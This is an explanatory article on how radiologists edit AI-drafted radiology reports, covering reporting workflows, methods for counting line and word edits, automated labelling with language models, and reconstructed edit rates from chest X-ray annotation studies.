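# How radiologists edit AI-drafted reports, and what the edits show about trust and oversight

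## How an AI draft becomes a signed radiology report

Radiologists, doctors who specialise in reading medical images, write reports on X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound examinations. In some hospitals, an AI system now writes the first draft, and the radiologist checks it against the images, makes any necessary changes and signs it. Comparing the draft with the signed report shows what the radiologist kept, removed, reworded and added. Hospitals and researchers can use these comparisons to judge the drafts, but it is harder to tell from them how carefully radiologists checked, because they may have left a line unchanged after verifying it or without reading it.

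### The report and its readers

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* calls the final report the "definitive documentation of the results of an imaging examination or procedure". Its suggested format opens with the patient, the referring doctor, the type of examination and the relevant clinical information. The most important parts for drafting are the findings and the impression, which many hospitals call the conclusion. The findings section describes what the images show in anatomical and radiological terms, and commonly covers normal organs as well as abnormal ones. The impression gives a diagnosis where the images allow one, alternatives where they do not, and any further tests the radiologist suggests. Final reports are short, averaging 131 words at University Hospital Basel, from about 51 for a radiograph (a plain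 X-ray) to 196 for a CT scan (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020, *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*).

The main reader, the doctor who ordered the examination, often cares most about the impression, or conclusion. Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026), in *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, surveyed 1,253 French physicians about CT and MRI reports. Of these, 81% always read the conclusion, 38% always read the findings, and 55.7% copied the conclusion word for word into their own notes. Only 7.4% of the physicians invited had replied, and most respondents were under 35, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But such copying means that a sentence a model wrote and a radiologist left alone can pass unchanged into the rest of the patient's record.

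Patients often read their reports before the ordering provider does. Imaging Technology News (2024) described a study by Nelly Tan and colleagues of a US health system that began releasing reports as soon as radiologists finalised them, to comply with a federal law. After the change, patients opened 44.0% of reports before the ordering provider did, up from 18.5%. For those reports, the radiologist was the last clinician to review the text before the patient read it.

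### Dictation, templates and trainees

Radiologists usually dictate their reports, and typists once transcribed the recordings. According to *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports*, speech recognition entered radiology in 1981, but speakers had to pause between words until programs that could follow continuous speech arrived in 1994. The limited evidence suggests that speech recognition makes more errors than typists did, and the radiologist has to find them. Some of these errors reverse the meaning of a sentence. In German, for example, *eine* (one) and *keine* (none) differ by a single consonant. Vosshenrich and colleagues found that these two words, along with "left" and "right", were the four that senior radiologists in Basel changed most often.

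Much of a report on a healthy patient is the same every time, so many radiologists start from a template. Some templates contain only headings, while others include a sentence describing each organ as normal, which the radiologist overwrites if it doesn't fit. According to *Improving radiology reporting locally and globally*, templates make reports more complete and consistent, but a badly designed generic template can do as much harm as good if it fails to address the clinical question. Prefilling the normal text may help little by itself. In a 2012 study by Hawkins and colleagues, listed in the review *Structured reporting in radiology*, prefilled templates alone changed neither the error rate nor the dictation time.

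Prefilled templates already pose the same problem as AI drafts. A signed report may include "The spleen is normal" because the radiologist looked at the spleen or because the sentence was in the template. But everyone in the department knows that the template's author never saw this patient. An AI draft reads like an observation of this particular patient, which gives the radiologist some reason to believe it and perhaps less reason to look again.

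A closer parallel to editing an AI draft is found in teaching hospitals, where a senior radiologist revises reports written by a resident, a qualified doctor training in radiology. In Basel, the resident dictates a first version, goes through the case with a senior colleague, corrects the text and submits it as a preliminary report. The senior radiologist then proofreads, edits and signs it. *Evaluation of radiology residents' reporting skills using large language models* sorts senior radiologists' revisions into categories that include adding a finding the resident missed, deleting something the senior radiologist considers normal, stating that a feared abnormality is absent, and correcting the wording or the diagnosis.

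Basel's software also tracks the resident's first version, from before the two doctors discuss the case. Vosshenrich and colleagues compared only the preliminary report with the signed one, so their counts exclude changes that came out of the discussion. The software needs at least two versions to compare, so it can't track a report that a senior radiologist dictates and signs at once. Over sixteen months, it could track 78,625 of the department's 142,888 reports.

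A trainee's text may also reach the ward before any senior radiologist has seen it. *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital* (Thormahlen, Wessels and Viljoen, 2024) found that about half of the responding clinicians at this Johannesburg hospital read a report as soon as it appeared. They were usually reading the trainee's provisional version, and the senior review of a night-time examination came only the next morning. In the French survey, Kassab and colleagues found that 14.8% of physicians treated a preliminary report as the final one. An AI draft that only the radiologist can see does not carry this risk, because it is released only when the radiologist signs it.

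### From image to signature

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how an AI draft becomes a signed report in live clinical care. The team built a drafting model for Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois, and studied its use on radiographs of all parts of the body between November 2023 and April 2024.

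As soon as the machine has taken the images, the hospital's record system sends them to a server with a few clinical details: the reason for the examination, the type of procedure, the type and timing of an earlier examination for comparison, and the radiologist's name. Software then arranges the images in one square, with the new ones on the right and the earlier ones on the left.

The model has two parts. An image encoder with 86 million parameters turns the square image into numerical features. A text decoder with 125 million parameters, tiny by the standards of current language models, uses those features and the clinical details to write the findings and conclusion. This takes a median of three seconds. Huang and colleagues trained the model on their own institution's reports. The input includes the radiologist's name, which could help the model match that person's phrasing and so reduce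 purely stylistic edits.

The text then appears in PowerScribe, the reporting software the radiologists already used, as fields in a template they can select. One example draft, for a painful right knee, lists a total knee replacement with its components in the expected position, no fracture or dislocation, and a large ossification behind the joint that "could represent an intraarticular body". Its one-sentence conclusion is a knee replacement without an acute complication. The radiologist can keep, delete or reword each of these claims separately.

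Finally, the radiologist checks the draft, edits it and signs the report, while a database logs the draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken. Huang and colleagues liken this to a senior doctor verifying a trainee's report. The comparison fits how the text is handled but is weaker for discussion, because a resident in Basel discusses the case with a senior colleague and can be asked about a doubtful shadow, while the Northwestern system provides only text.

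The text log also doesn't record which parts of the image a radiologist examined before changing "left" to "right" or leaving the other lines alone, because radiologists edit reports and view images in different applications. Imaging Technology News' *Transforming the Radiology Experience Through Integrated AI* (2026) describes a working day split between separate applications for viewing images, viewing clinical information, launching AI tools, and dictating and finalising reports. Nor can the log show whether the radiologist formed an opinion before reading the draft. The timing of the AI output may well affect the result, and EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* lists timing and interface design among the factors that researchers want assessed.

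### Drafts from images and drafts from dictated findings

The Northwestern model drafts from the images, but a more established group of tools works from the radiologist's dictation instead. The radiologist reads the examination and dictates the findings, and a language model turns them into an impression. Rad AI, a US company, sells one such tool, which imitates the individual radiologist's language. Rad AI's co-founder Jeff Chang told Hardner (2026), in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, that the tool cuts the number of words a radiologist has to speak by about a third.

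An unchanged line means something different when a model drafts from images than when it works from dictation. A model that drafts from images can report something the image does not show or omit something it does, and the radiologist can discover either error only by looking at the image. A model that works from dictation starts from what a radiologist has already seen. It can still drop a finding, give a minor one too much prominence or draw the wrong conclusion, but the radiologist can catch most of these errors by comparing the draft with the dictation. If the radiologist overlooked a tumour, the impression will leave it out too, and comparing the two texts won't reveal it.

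Style strongly affects which impressions radiologists prefer. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared the original impressions in 200 CT reports from a cancer centre with those of a commercial model fine-tuned on the centre's own reports and those of a general-purpose language model. The general-purpose model's impressions averaged 75 words, the radiologists' 41 and the fine-tuned model's 34. Radiologists strongly preferred both of the shorter kinds. The oncologists who would use the reports had no significant preference, so a radiologist who shortens a long impression may be fixing something the oncologist would not have minded.

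Some products fall between these groups. Sridharan and colleagues (2026) studied one at Changi General Hospital in Singapore in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*. Its detection model looks for a fixed list of abnormalities on chest X-rays, such as a nodule or a collapsed lung. The software shows each suspected finding as a tag with a probability and a heat map. The radiologist agrees or disagrees, and the accepted findings go into a structured template, where the radiologist can add free text about anything outside the list. The radiologist therefore does much of the editing before the report text is drafted. Presto, from the company HOPPR, also puts AI findings into each radiologist's own template, using models the practice has chosen (*HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows*, Imaging Technology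 News, 2026). According to Hardner, Rad AI's newest software expands a few spoken words into a full report and can carry over findings from earlier examinations.

By late 2026, impression-writing tools were in wide use, according to Phadke and colleagues, several of whom work for Rad AI. Tools that draft full reports from images were at an earlier stage. HOPPR put Presto on sale in June, and in September Yesil Science's *AI radiology reporting bypasses hospital sales cycles* (2026) reported that a major radiology practice was deploying its own AI reporting software to thousands of clinicians. Other companies were still preparing products for the US market. Reuter's *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (2026) reported that Aidoc, which had received an FDA breakthrough designation, was developing a feature to draft chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings.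 A company statement from November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), announced the same status for another drafting system. The designation speeds up FDA review but does not itself permit a sale.

### Where researchers observe the edits

Evidence about editing comes from three settings. In annotation exercises, radiologists correct or rate drafts outside patient care, usually with instructions on what counts as a fault. In reader studies, they write reports for a fixed set of cases under controlled conditions, often once with the AI draft and once without. In live practice, they edit drafts for real patients, and researchers analyze the logs.

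A radiologist may edit the same draft differently in an annotation exercise than in live work. If a sentence about the heart is accurate but clumsy, an annotator told to mark every fault will probably change it. On a busy shift, the same person may leave it because the meaning is right and forty more examinations are waiting. But a signed report carries the radiologist's name, so someone particular about style may rewrite sentences in live work that they would accept as correct in an exercise. Phadke and colleagues acknowledge that their raters judged finished impressions without time pressure or competing demands, and that these pressures may change how a reader perceives quality and usefulness.

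A reader study comes closer to ordinary work when participants produce whole reports. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) asked radiologists to report chest CT scans by modifying either a standard template or a simulated AI draft, because in practice doctors interpret the images and write the report in parallel. The main advantage of reader studies is that researchers control the material, so they can plant an error in a draft and see whether anyone removes it. But participants know that they are in a study and that no patient will be treated based on their report. Their habits can also change during the study. In an experiment described in Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times*, readers accepted 54.6% of drafts without edits at the start and 60.2% at the end.

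Records from clinical use show how radiologists edit drafts when patients' care depends on the report, but these records are prone to selection bias. At Northwestern, only some radiologists had access to the drafts, and they chose whether to select the template that contained them. A radiologist who glances at a poor draft and dictates from scratch produces no edited draft, so the edit counts may leave out the worst drafts. Huang and colleagues also had no independently written report on the same images to compare with each edited one.

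The Singapore study mixed these conditions. Eight radiologists first reported chest X-rays in their live work, without AI. After a four-week gap, they reported the same X-rays again with the drafting tool, which they had to use. Because the radiologists and images were the same in both rounds, the reporting times are closely comparable. But the edits all come from the second round, when each X-ray already had a report.

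## How edits to a draft are counted

Researchers count edits by dividing the draft and the corrected or signed report into units, deciding which units correspond, and labeling the differences. Different choices at each step can give quite different edit rates for the same two texts.

### Lines and labels

Radiology studies usually count edits by line, meaning a sentence or a sentence-like fragment such as "Pulmonary edema." *FineRadScore* (2024), by Huang, Banerjee and colleagues (a different team from the one at Northwestern), splits chest X-ray reports at each full stop followed by a space, unless a digit comes just before the stop. This exception keeps list numbers with their items, but it also joins any sentence that ends in a number to the next one.

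Punctuation alone can change the share of lines counted as edited. A draft may rule out consolidation, effusion and pneumothorax in three short lines or one long one. If the patient does have an effusion, the radiologist must correct one of the three lines in the first case and the only line in the second.

The next step is to pair each line of the draft with its corrected version. In an annotation exercise, the radiologist does this while correcting. In the one run by Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, annotators edited a copy of each faulty line, typed a delete mark for a line they wanted to remove, or added a row for something missing. But a hospital may have only the draft and the final report, so software has to work out which sentences correspond.

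Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, counted edits to outpatient visit notes that AI systems had drafted from recorded conversations. They scored the similarity of draft and final sentences. A pair scoring 97 or more counted as equal, and a pair scoring from 75 to just under 97 counted as a replacement. Unmatched draft sentences counted as drops, and unmatched final sentences counted as inserts. There were 216,199 drops, 165,939 inserts and 52,542 replacements. Some of the drops and inserts are probably the old and new versions of a sentence rewritten so heavily that the pair scored below 75, but the totals don't show how many.

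The upper cutoff could instead miss an edit that reverses a sentence's meaning. If the score compares characters, changing *eine* ("a") to *keine* ("no") in a 40-character German sentence leaves a similarity of about 99, which would count as no edit.

Most line-based methods use four labels, three of which apply to draft lines. A draft line is unchanged if it appears in the final report as drafted, deleted if the radiologist removed it without replacing it, and rewritten if the radiologist replaced it with altered text on the same matter. Every draft line gets one of these three labels, so their shares add up to 100%. The edit rate is the share deleted or rewritten.

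An insertion is a new line that corresponds to nothing in the draft, so insertions can't be expressed as a share of draft lines. The number of inserted lines also depends on how the radiologist punctuates. Huang, Banerjee and colleagues therefore recorded only whether the radiologist had added at least one line to each report.

### A worked example

One example in Huang, Banerjee and colleagues' instructions to their labelling model is short enough to count by hand. The patient has an endotracheal tube, which is a breathing tube in the windpipe. The carina is the point where the windpipe divides. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, pulmonary edema is fluid in the lungs, and a pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

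| Line | Draft | Label | Corrected report | Words in draft | Words in corrected report | Matching words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable position of endotracheal tube projects 2.2 cm above the carina. | Rewrite | Endotracheal tube projects approximately 2.2 cm above the carina. | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | Minimal atelectasis at the right lung base. | Rewrite | Minimal atelectasis at the left and right lung bases. | 7 | 9 | 6 |
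| 3 | Moderate cardiomegaly. | Unchanged | Same text | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Pulmonary edema. | Deletion | No text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | The presence of a minimal left pleural effusion cannot be excluded. | Unchanged | Same text | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | | | | 33 | 31 | 27 |

Two of the five lines are unchanged (40%), two are rewritten (40%) and one is deleted (20%), so the edit rate is 60%. There are no insertions.

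The editing looks lighter when counted in words. Of the draft's 33 words, 27 appear in the final report in the same order, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The radiologist deleted five words ("stable position of" and "pulmonary edema"), replaced one ("base" with "bases") and inserted three ("approximately" and "left and"). The six deleted and replaced words make up 18% of the draft.

A similarity ratio combines these counts into one number between 0, for texts with nothing in common, and 1, for identical texts. Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, used this version, in which a token is a unit of text such as a word:

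Similarity ratio = 2 × matching tokens / total tokens in both texts

In this example, the ratio is 2 × 27 / (33 + 31) = 54 / 64, or 0.84. If the software treats "Endotracheal" and "endotracheal" as different words, there are 26 matches and the ratio is 0.81.

Line and word counts don't show how much an edit matters, so Huang, Banerjee and colleagues also recorded how severe each error was. Both rewrites in this example corrected errors rated "not actionable". The word "stable" referred to an earlier image that did not exist, and the missing atelectasis would not have changed the treatment. The false report of pulmonary edema was an urgent error, because a doctor might have given the patient diuretics for it. That line is one of the three edited lines but contains only two of the 33 draft words.

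The ratio can also be the same for a harmless edit and a dangerous one. Huang, Banerjee and colleagues give the example of "there is a focal lesion" and "there is no focal lesion". Four of the five words match, so the ratio is 0.80, the same as for the edit to the tube line.

### One rewrite or two edits

Another reader could reasonably count the atelectasis edit as a deletion plus an insertion. The similarity ratio for that pair of lines is 2 × 6 / (7 + 9), or 0.75. If this ratio were used as the score, the pair would only just reach Zhou and colleagues' lower cutoff. If the cutoff were one point higher, the two lines would no longer be paired, and the figures would change as follows.

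| Measure | Atelectasis edit as a rewrite | Atelectasis edit as a deletion plus an insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged lines | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Rewrites | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Deletions | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Insertions in the report | 0 | 1 |
| Total edits | 3 | 4 |
| Draft words kept | 27 of 33 (82%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| Similarity ratio | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The word figures fall because this calculation, like Zhou and colleagues' method, counts shared words only within paired lines. The two atelectasis lines are no longer paired, so their six shared words don't count as matches. The share of unchanged lines stays at 40% only because it is calculated from the five draft lines. If the inserted line were included, the share would be two of six, or 33%.

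The choice of label also affects what the edit seems to show about the draft. The draft described a real abnormality but gave only part of its location. If the edit is labeled as a deletion and an insertion, someone who reads deletions as false findings and insertions as omissions would count one of each.

Counts from word-level software are ambiguous in the same way. Delbrouck and colleagues asked five radiologists to correct reports that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had reorganised under standard headings. In one case, the radiologist shortened the first of four numbered items and removed the other three, which covered the heart, the absence of a pneumothorax and a dialysis catheter. The published count for this edit is 0 deletions and 35 replacements, because the program counts removed words as replacements whenever new text takes their place, even if the new text is about something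 else. The similarity ratio was 0.29, since eight tokens in each text matched, out of 56 in the two texts combined. One of the eight matches was accidental, because the program paired the "with" in the catheter item with an unrelated "with" in the new first item.

How often radiologists edit a section and how much of its text they change can also rank sections differently. In the study by Delbrouck and colleagues, radiologists edited 70% of the 233 findings sections and 56% of the 233 impressions. But they changed a smaller share of the text in the findings, where the average similarity between the draft and the edited version was 0.88, against 0.77 for the impressions.

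In Basel, Vosshenrich and colleagues counted added and deleted words. They left out words such as "the" and "a", and grouped forms of a German word that differ only in their endings. Changing "left" to "right" counts as two changes in their system, one addition and one deletion, but as a single replacement in the system Delbrouck and colleagues used.

Other researchers count character changes. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) measured how residents edited AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays. They used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, and divided it by the length of the longer text. By this measure, the residents edited 31.5% of the average draft. They also used a language model to represent the meaning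 of each text as a list of numbers, and by that measure the same edits changed the drafts by only 2.4%. The second figure doesn't measure the share of statements that were wrong, because two summaries of the same hospital stay contain much of the same information and their numbers can be very close even if one summary names the wrong drug.

### Labelling by machine

Huang, Banerjee and colleagues built FineRadScore to automate labelling, which is slow by hand. A language model receives a draft and a reference report and lists the fewest line-by-line corrections that would make the draft's content match the reference, with a severity rating and a comment for each. In the main tests, the reference was the same draft after a radiologist had corrected it. Two radiologists had annotated drafts for 100 chest X-ray studies, and the researchers checked whether the model gave each line the same label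 as the radiologist.

With GPT-4, FineRadScore left unchanged 94.85% of the lines that the radiologist had left unchanged. It matched 86.80% of the radiologist's rewrites and 80.60% of the deletions, but it made an insertion in only 68.75% of the reports in which the radiologist had inserted at least one line. Often the radiologist had deleted one line and inserted another where GPT-4 made a single rewrite.

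These disagreements have little to do with reading X-rays, because GPT-4 was given the radiologist's corrected text. It could arrive at the same final wording with a different set of edits. When the researchers applied GPT-4's corrections to the drafts, the average score for word overlap with the radiologists' versions rose from 0.42 to 0.90.

Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, did much better on insertions, making one in 93.75% of the reports where the radiologist had, so ambiguous labels do not explain the whole gap. But on an older set of annotated reports, it left alone only 73.38% of the lines that radiologists had left alone, compared with 91.18% for GPT-4. A hospital that switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus as its labeller could therefore see its edit rate rise even if its radiologists were working exactly as before.

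The annotators had instructions to make as few corrections as possible, which kept the two texts close in wording. Huang, Banerjee and colleagues then tested the labeller on texts that differed more. Reordering the sentences in the corrected report had a limited effect, and GPT-4 still matched 92.90% of unchanged lines. Paraphrasing the draft lowered agreement on unchanged lines much more, to 72.34% for GPT-4 and 51.06% for Opus.

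They also compared drafts with paraphrases that had the same meaning, so the correct number of corrections was zero. GPT-4 proposed an average of 0.75 corrections per report and Opus proposed 3.5, even though both had instructions to ignore style. Signed reports from live practice may resemble these paraphrases more than they resemble the minimal corrections, since radiologists can reword lines to suit themselves. An automated count of rewrites could therefore include many stylistic edits.

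One safeguard is to have a person check an AI-generated list of edits. For *RADAR* (2026), a test set for systems that review CT reports, GPT-4o listed the differences between preliminary and final reports. A senior radiologist then rejected incorrect entries and added differences it had missed. *RADAR* sorted the edits by purpose into corrections, additions and clarifications.

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) counts edits by purpose. An "atomic edit" covers all the changes a clinician makes for one reason, however many sentences they touch. If a radiologist removes a falsely reported pneumothorax from both the findings and the impression, the two deletions count as one atomic edit.

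Software then has to infer the reason for an edit from the text, which is still hard for newer models. Jeong and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify edits to summaries of hospital stays. It agreed with experts on 75% of edits when classifying whether the clinical content had changed, but on only 52% when classifying whether an edit was a general improvement or a personal preference. The second test covered 25 edits, and the three experts who judged each edit all agreed on only 64% of them.

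### Weighting by content

Companies that sell drafting tools often report the share of the draft that survived. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, give a formal version of this measure, which they call Effort Reduction. Both work for Knowtex, a company whose software drafts visit notes, and the figures come from its own product. For one note the formula is:

Effort Reduction = draft tokens retained in the signed note / all draft tokens

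For the chest X-ray example, Effort Reduction is 27 / 33, or 82%. The formula doesn't count anything the clinician adds. If the radiologist had also inserted a ten-word sentence about a missed lung nodule, Effort Reduction would still be 82%, while the similarity ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.73. A draft can therefore omit the most important finding and still get a perfect score if the radiologist keeps all of its text.

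Kang and Zhang weight notes by content when combining them, so a long draft counts for more than a short one. If a radiologist keeps every word of a 196-word CT draft and none of a 51-word radiograph draft, the content-weighted figure is 196 / 247, or 79%, but the simple average of the two reports is 50%. The weighted figure is a better measure of how much text was kept overall, while the simple average better reflects how much of a typical draft was kept.

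Kang and Zhang report an Effort Reduction of 97.99% across more than a million signed notes in thirteen medical specialties. This figure doesn't count formatting edits, which touched 2.3% of the draft's tokens. Counting them would give at least 95.7%, and possibly more, because some formatting edits may have touched words that already counted as changed.

The figure is hard to interpret because Kang and Zhang withheld the share of delivered drafts that clinicians signed, the share of each final note that the system wrote, and how much retention varied between notes. They acknowledge that a reader cannot tell whether clinicians kept substantive clinical content or template text that they never meant to edit. The system also draws on the patient's previous signed note, so some of the retained text may be old material that nobody reread. Retention also does not measure accuracy, since a clinician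 can sign a wrong statement. Measuring the catch rate, the share of wrong lines that the reviewer corrects, requires drafts with known errors.

An overall figure can also hide large differences between users. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* used another vendor's count of retained words, which was available for only 960 of 7,545 notes. The median note had 9.0% of its words changed, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

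### What a text comparison leaves out

None of these methods records why someone made an edit. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians about their changes. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, to be protected legally if the diagnosis turned out differently. Comparing the draft with the final note would show the same edit if the clinician had become less sure of the diagnosis.

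Some edits add facts that the drafting system never had. In a set of 30,000 AI-drafted visit notes, Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change not supported by the material given to the model. Similarly, a radiologist may add a detail after a phone call from the surgeon, and the edit counts as an insertion, just as it would if the draft had omitted something visible in the image.

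Edit counts also omit the order in which the radiologist worked. The Basel software, for instance, collects report text only every 15 minutes. If a radiologist changes a line, looks at the image again and restores the original wording before saving, the line counts as unchanged.

Like the Northwestern log, the text also doesn't show whether anyone looked at the image. Kang and Zhang propose recording active review time alongside retention, so that a draft kept almost unchanged after almost no review would stand out as a possible rubber stamp. But a radiologist could spend a full minute on a report without checking the heart.

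## How often lines are kept, deleted, rewritten or added

In the studies that counted edits to AI-drafted chest X-ray reports line by line, radiologists left between 20% and 90% of the lines unchanged. Each study was an annotation exercise with one to four radiologists, using drafts from models released between 2021 and 2024. Some newer models do much better, so these rates are out of date. But the studies still show which errors lead to which edits, and how much an edit rate depends on the instructions and the length of a line.

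### The ReFiSco datasets

The largest of these records is ReFiSco (Report Fix and Score), which has two versions. For version 0, Tian, Hartung and colleagues (*ReFiSco*, 2023) randomly chose 60 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with their reports. Each examination had a single frontal image and no references to earlier examinations. For each one, the team gathered three impressions, one written by a radiologist and one each from the models X-REM and CXR-RePaiR. Both models retrieve existing report text that matches an image instead of composing new sentences.

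After 30 minutes of training, four practising radiologists each worked through all 60 X-rays. For each image, they saw one of the three impressions, chosen at random, and did not know its source. Together they annotated 240 reports, of which about 80 were probably human-written.

Huang, Banerjee and colleagues built version 1 to test their automated labeller. They took 100 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, used a 2021 model called ClsGen to write the findings, and had GPT-4 summarise each set of findings as an impression. This gave 200 AI-drafted reports. A radiologist with seven years' experience and a resident divided the reports between them, so only one person annotated each report. The examinations came from only 14 patients, so the same enlarged heart or pacemaker may appear many times.

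The annotators for both versions had the same instructions to correct the meaning and ignore the style. For example, they were to leave "no pleural effusion is seen" unchanged, even though "no pleural effusion" would do. A wrong size or location counted as an error. They also rated the severity of each error, considering that the patients were in intensive care.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples from the instructions |
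|---|---|---|
| No error | The line is correct | |
| Not actionable | Unlikely to affect treatment | An old rib fracture; a "stable" finding when there is no earlier image |
| Actionable, nonurgent | Could affect the patient's health later if nobody acts | A lung nodule that needs follow-up |
| Urgent | Likely to harm the patient if nobody acts soon | A missed pneumonia; a breathing tube slightly out of place |
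| Emergent | Needs immediate treatment | A missed tension pneumothorax (air trapped in the chest under pressure); a breathing tube badly out of place |

Version 1 added a rating called "invalid comparison" for lines that refer to an earlier examination that doesn't exist. In version 0, annotators rated these lines "not actionable".

### Working out the counts

Huang, Banerjee and colleagues charted the edits in both versions. According to the caption, radiologists left most lines unchanged, deleted and rewrote lines at similar rates, and inserted at least one line in slightly under half of the reports. The caption gives no numbers, but readers can work most of them out from the automated labeller's accuracy scores.

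Deletions in version 1, for instance, have four percentage scores: one each for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and a second for each model after the researchers reordered the sentences of the corrected report. The smallest number of deletions that can produce all four percentages is 268. The same method gives the other counts below.

| Count | GPT-4 | Opus | GPT-4, reordered | Opus, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
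| Version 1: 268 deletions | 216/268 = 80.60% | 261/268 = 97.39% | 221/268 = 82.46% | 255/268 = 95.15% |
| Version 1: 250 rewrites | 217/250 = 86.80% | 235/250 = 94.00% | 229/250 = 91.60% | 232/250 = 92.80% |
| Version 1: 96 reports with an insertion | 66/96 = 68.75% | 90/96 = 93.75% | 77/96 = 80.21% | 92/96 = 95.83% |
| Version 0: 680 unchanged lines | 620/680 = 91.18% | 499/680 = 73.38% | 586/680 = 86.18% | 419/680 = 61.62% |
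| Version 0: 122 deletions | 84/122 = 68.85% | 108/122 = 88.52% | 84/122 = 68.85% | 109/122 = 89.34% |
| Version 0: 232 rewrites | 202/232 = 87.07% | 213/232 = 91.81% | 201/232 = 86.64% | 214/232 = 92.24% |
| Version 0: 79 reports with an insertion | 57/79 = 72.15% | 75/79 = 94.94% | 49/79 = 62.03% | 70/79 = 88.61% |

These counts are reconstructed, not published, but the matches are very unlikely to be luck. With 268 deletions, a labeller can get only 269 of the about 10,000 percentages with two decimal places, and all four published scores are among those 269.

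Version 0 therefore had 1,034 annotated lines. Radiologists left 680 (66%) unchanged, rewrote 232 (22%) and deleted 122 (12%), for an edit rate of 34%. They rewrote almost twice as many lines as they deleted, so the caption's "similar rates" fits only version 1, which had 250 rewrites and 268 deletions.

The caption's figure for insertions has the same problem. Radiologists inserted a line in 96 of about 200 reports in version 1 (48%) and 79 of about 240 in version 0 (33%). Pooling the two versions gives 390 deletions and 482 rewrites, with insertions in 40% of reports. The pooled figures are closer to the caption's but don't show the difference between the versions.

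The number of unchanged lines in version 1 can't be recovered from the four scores (94.85%, 90.86%, 92.90% and 80.35%), because no count up to about 1,400 produces all of them. Radiologists deleted or rewrote 518 lines in that version. If they left most of its lines unchanged, more than 518 were unchanged and the edit rate was below 50%.

One of the reconstruction's two weak points is that any multiple of a count gives the same percentages. If version 0 had 244 deletions instead of 122, deletions and rewrites would be about equal there too. But the labeller's four scores would then all have to be even numbers of lines, and the chance of that is roughly 1 in 16.

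The other is the total of 240 reports. Huang, Banerjee and colleagues list the human-written reports among those they tested. If they actually left those reports out, the total would be about 160 and the share with insertions would be 49%, which does match the caption. If they included them, the version 0 rates cover a mix of AI-written and human-written reports.

Tian and colleagues warn that version 0 is small and gives only initial insight into the errors radiologists find. The balance between deletions and rewrites also varies with the kind of document. In the visit notes Zhou and colleagues studied, clinicians deleted about four sentences for every one they replaced.

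### Why the share of unchanged lines varies so much

The lowest share of unchanged lines comes from a test of SAE-Rad, which Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) describe in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*. SAE-Rad breaks an image down into features, such as a pacemaker or an enlarged heart, and a language model combines the features' written descriptions into a findings section.

One radiologist, at the UK training grade ST3, reviewed three findings sections for each of ten X-rays. SAE-Rad wrote one, a larger model called CheXagent wrote another, and a simple baseline copied the third from the most similar X-ray in the training data. The radiologist did not know where each section came from, and could keep, edit or delete sentences but not add new ones.

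The radiologist edited or deleted 132 of the 165 sentences (80%). Abdulaal and colleagues do not report edits and deletions separately. Of the 132 sentences, 81 (61%) had errors with no clinical impact, 35 had errors with a minor impact and 16 had errors with a significant impact. So 51 of the 165 sentences (31%) had an error with some clinical impact.

The systems had similar overall edit rates of 76% for SAE-Rad, 84% for CheXagent and 80% for the baseline, even though the baseline's text described a different patient. Edits with a significant impact varied more, with three for SAE-Rad, five for the baseline and eight for CheXagent. But ten X-rays are too few to rank the systems on those numbers.

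Microsoft's MAIRA-2 model did far better in a review with a similar design. In *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024), a thoracic radiologist reviewed 20 randomly chosen findings sections containing 135 sentences. The radiologist made 25 corrections: 11 rewrites, 2 deletions and 12 insertions. The rewrites and deletions leave 122 sentences (90%) unchanged, although the paper reports 123. Six of the 20 reports needed no correction.

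| Exercise | Draft lines | Unchanged | Rewritten | Deleted | Reports with an insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFiSco version 0 (reconstructed) | 1,034 | 680 (66%) | 232 (22%) | 122 (12%) | 79 of about 240 (33%) |
| ReFiSco version 1 (reconstructed) | Unknown | Unknown | 250 | 268 | 96 of about 200 (48%) |
| SAE-Rad study | 165 | 33 (20%) | 132 (80%), including deletions | Not counted separately | No option to insert |
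| MAIRA-2 review | 135 | 122 (90%) | 11 (8%) | 2 (1%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

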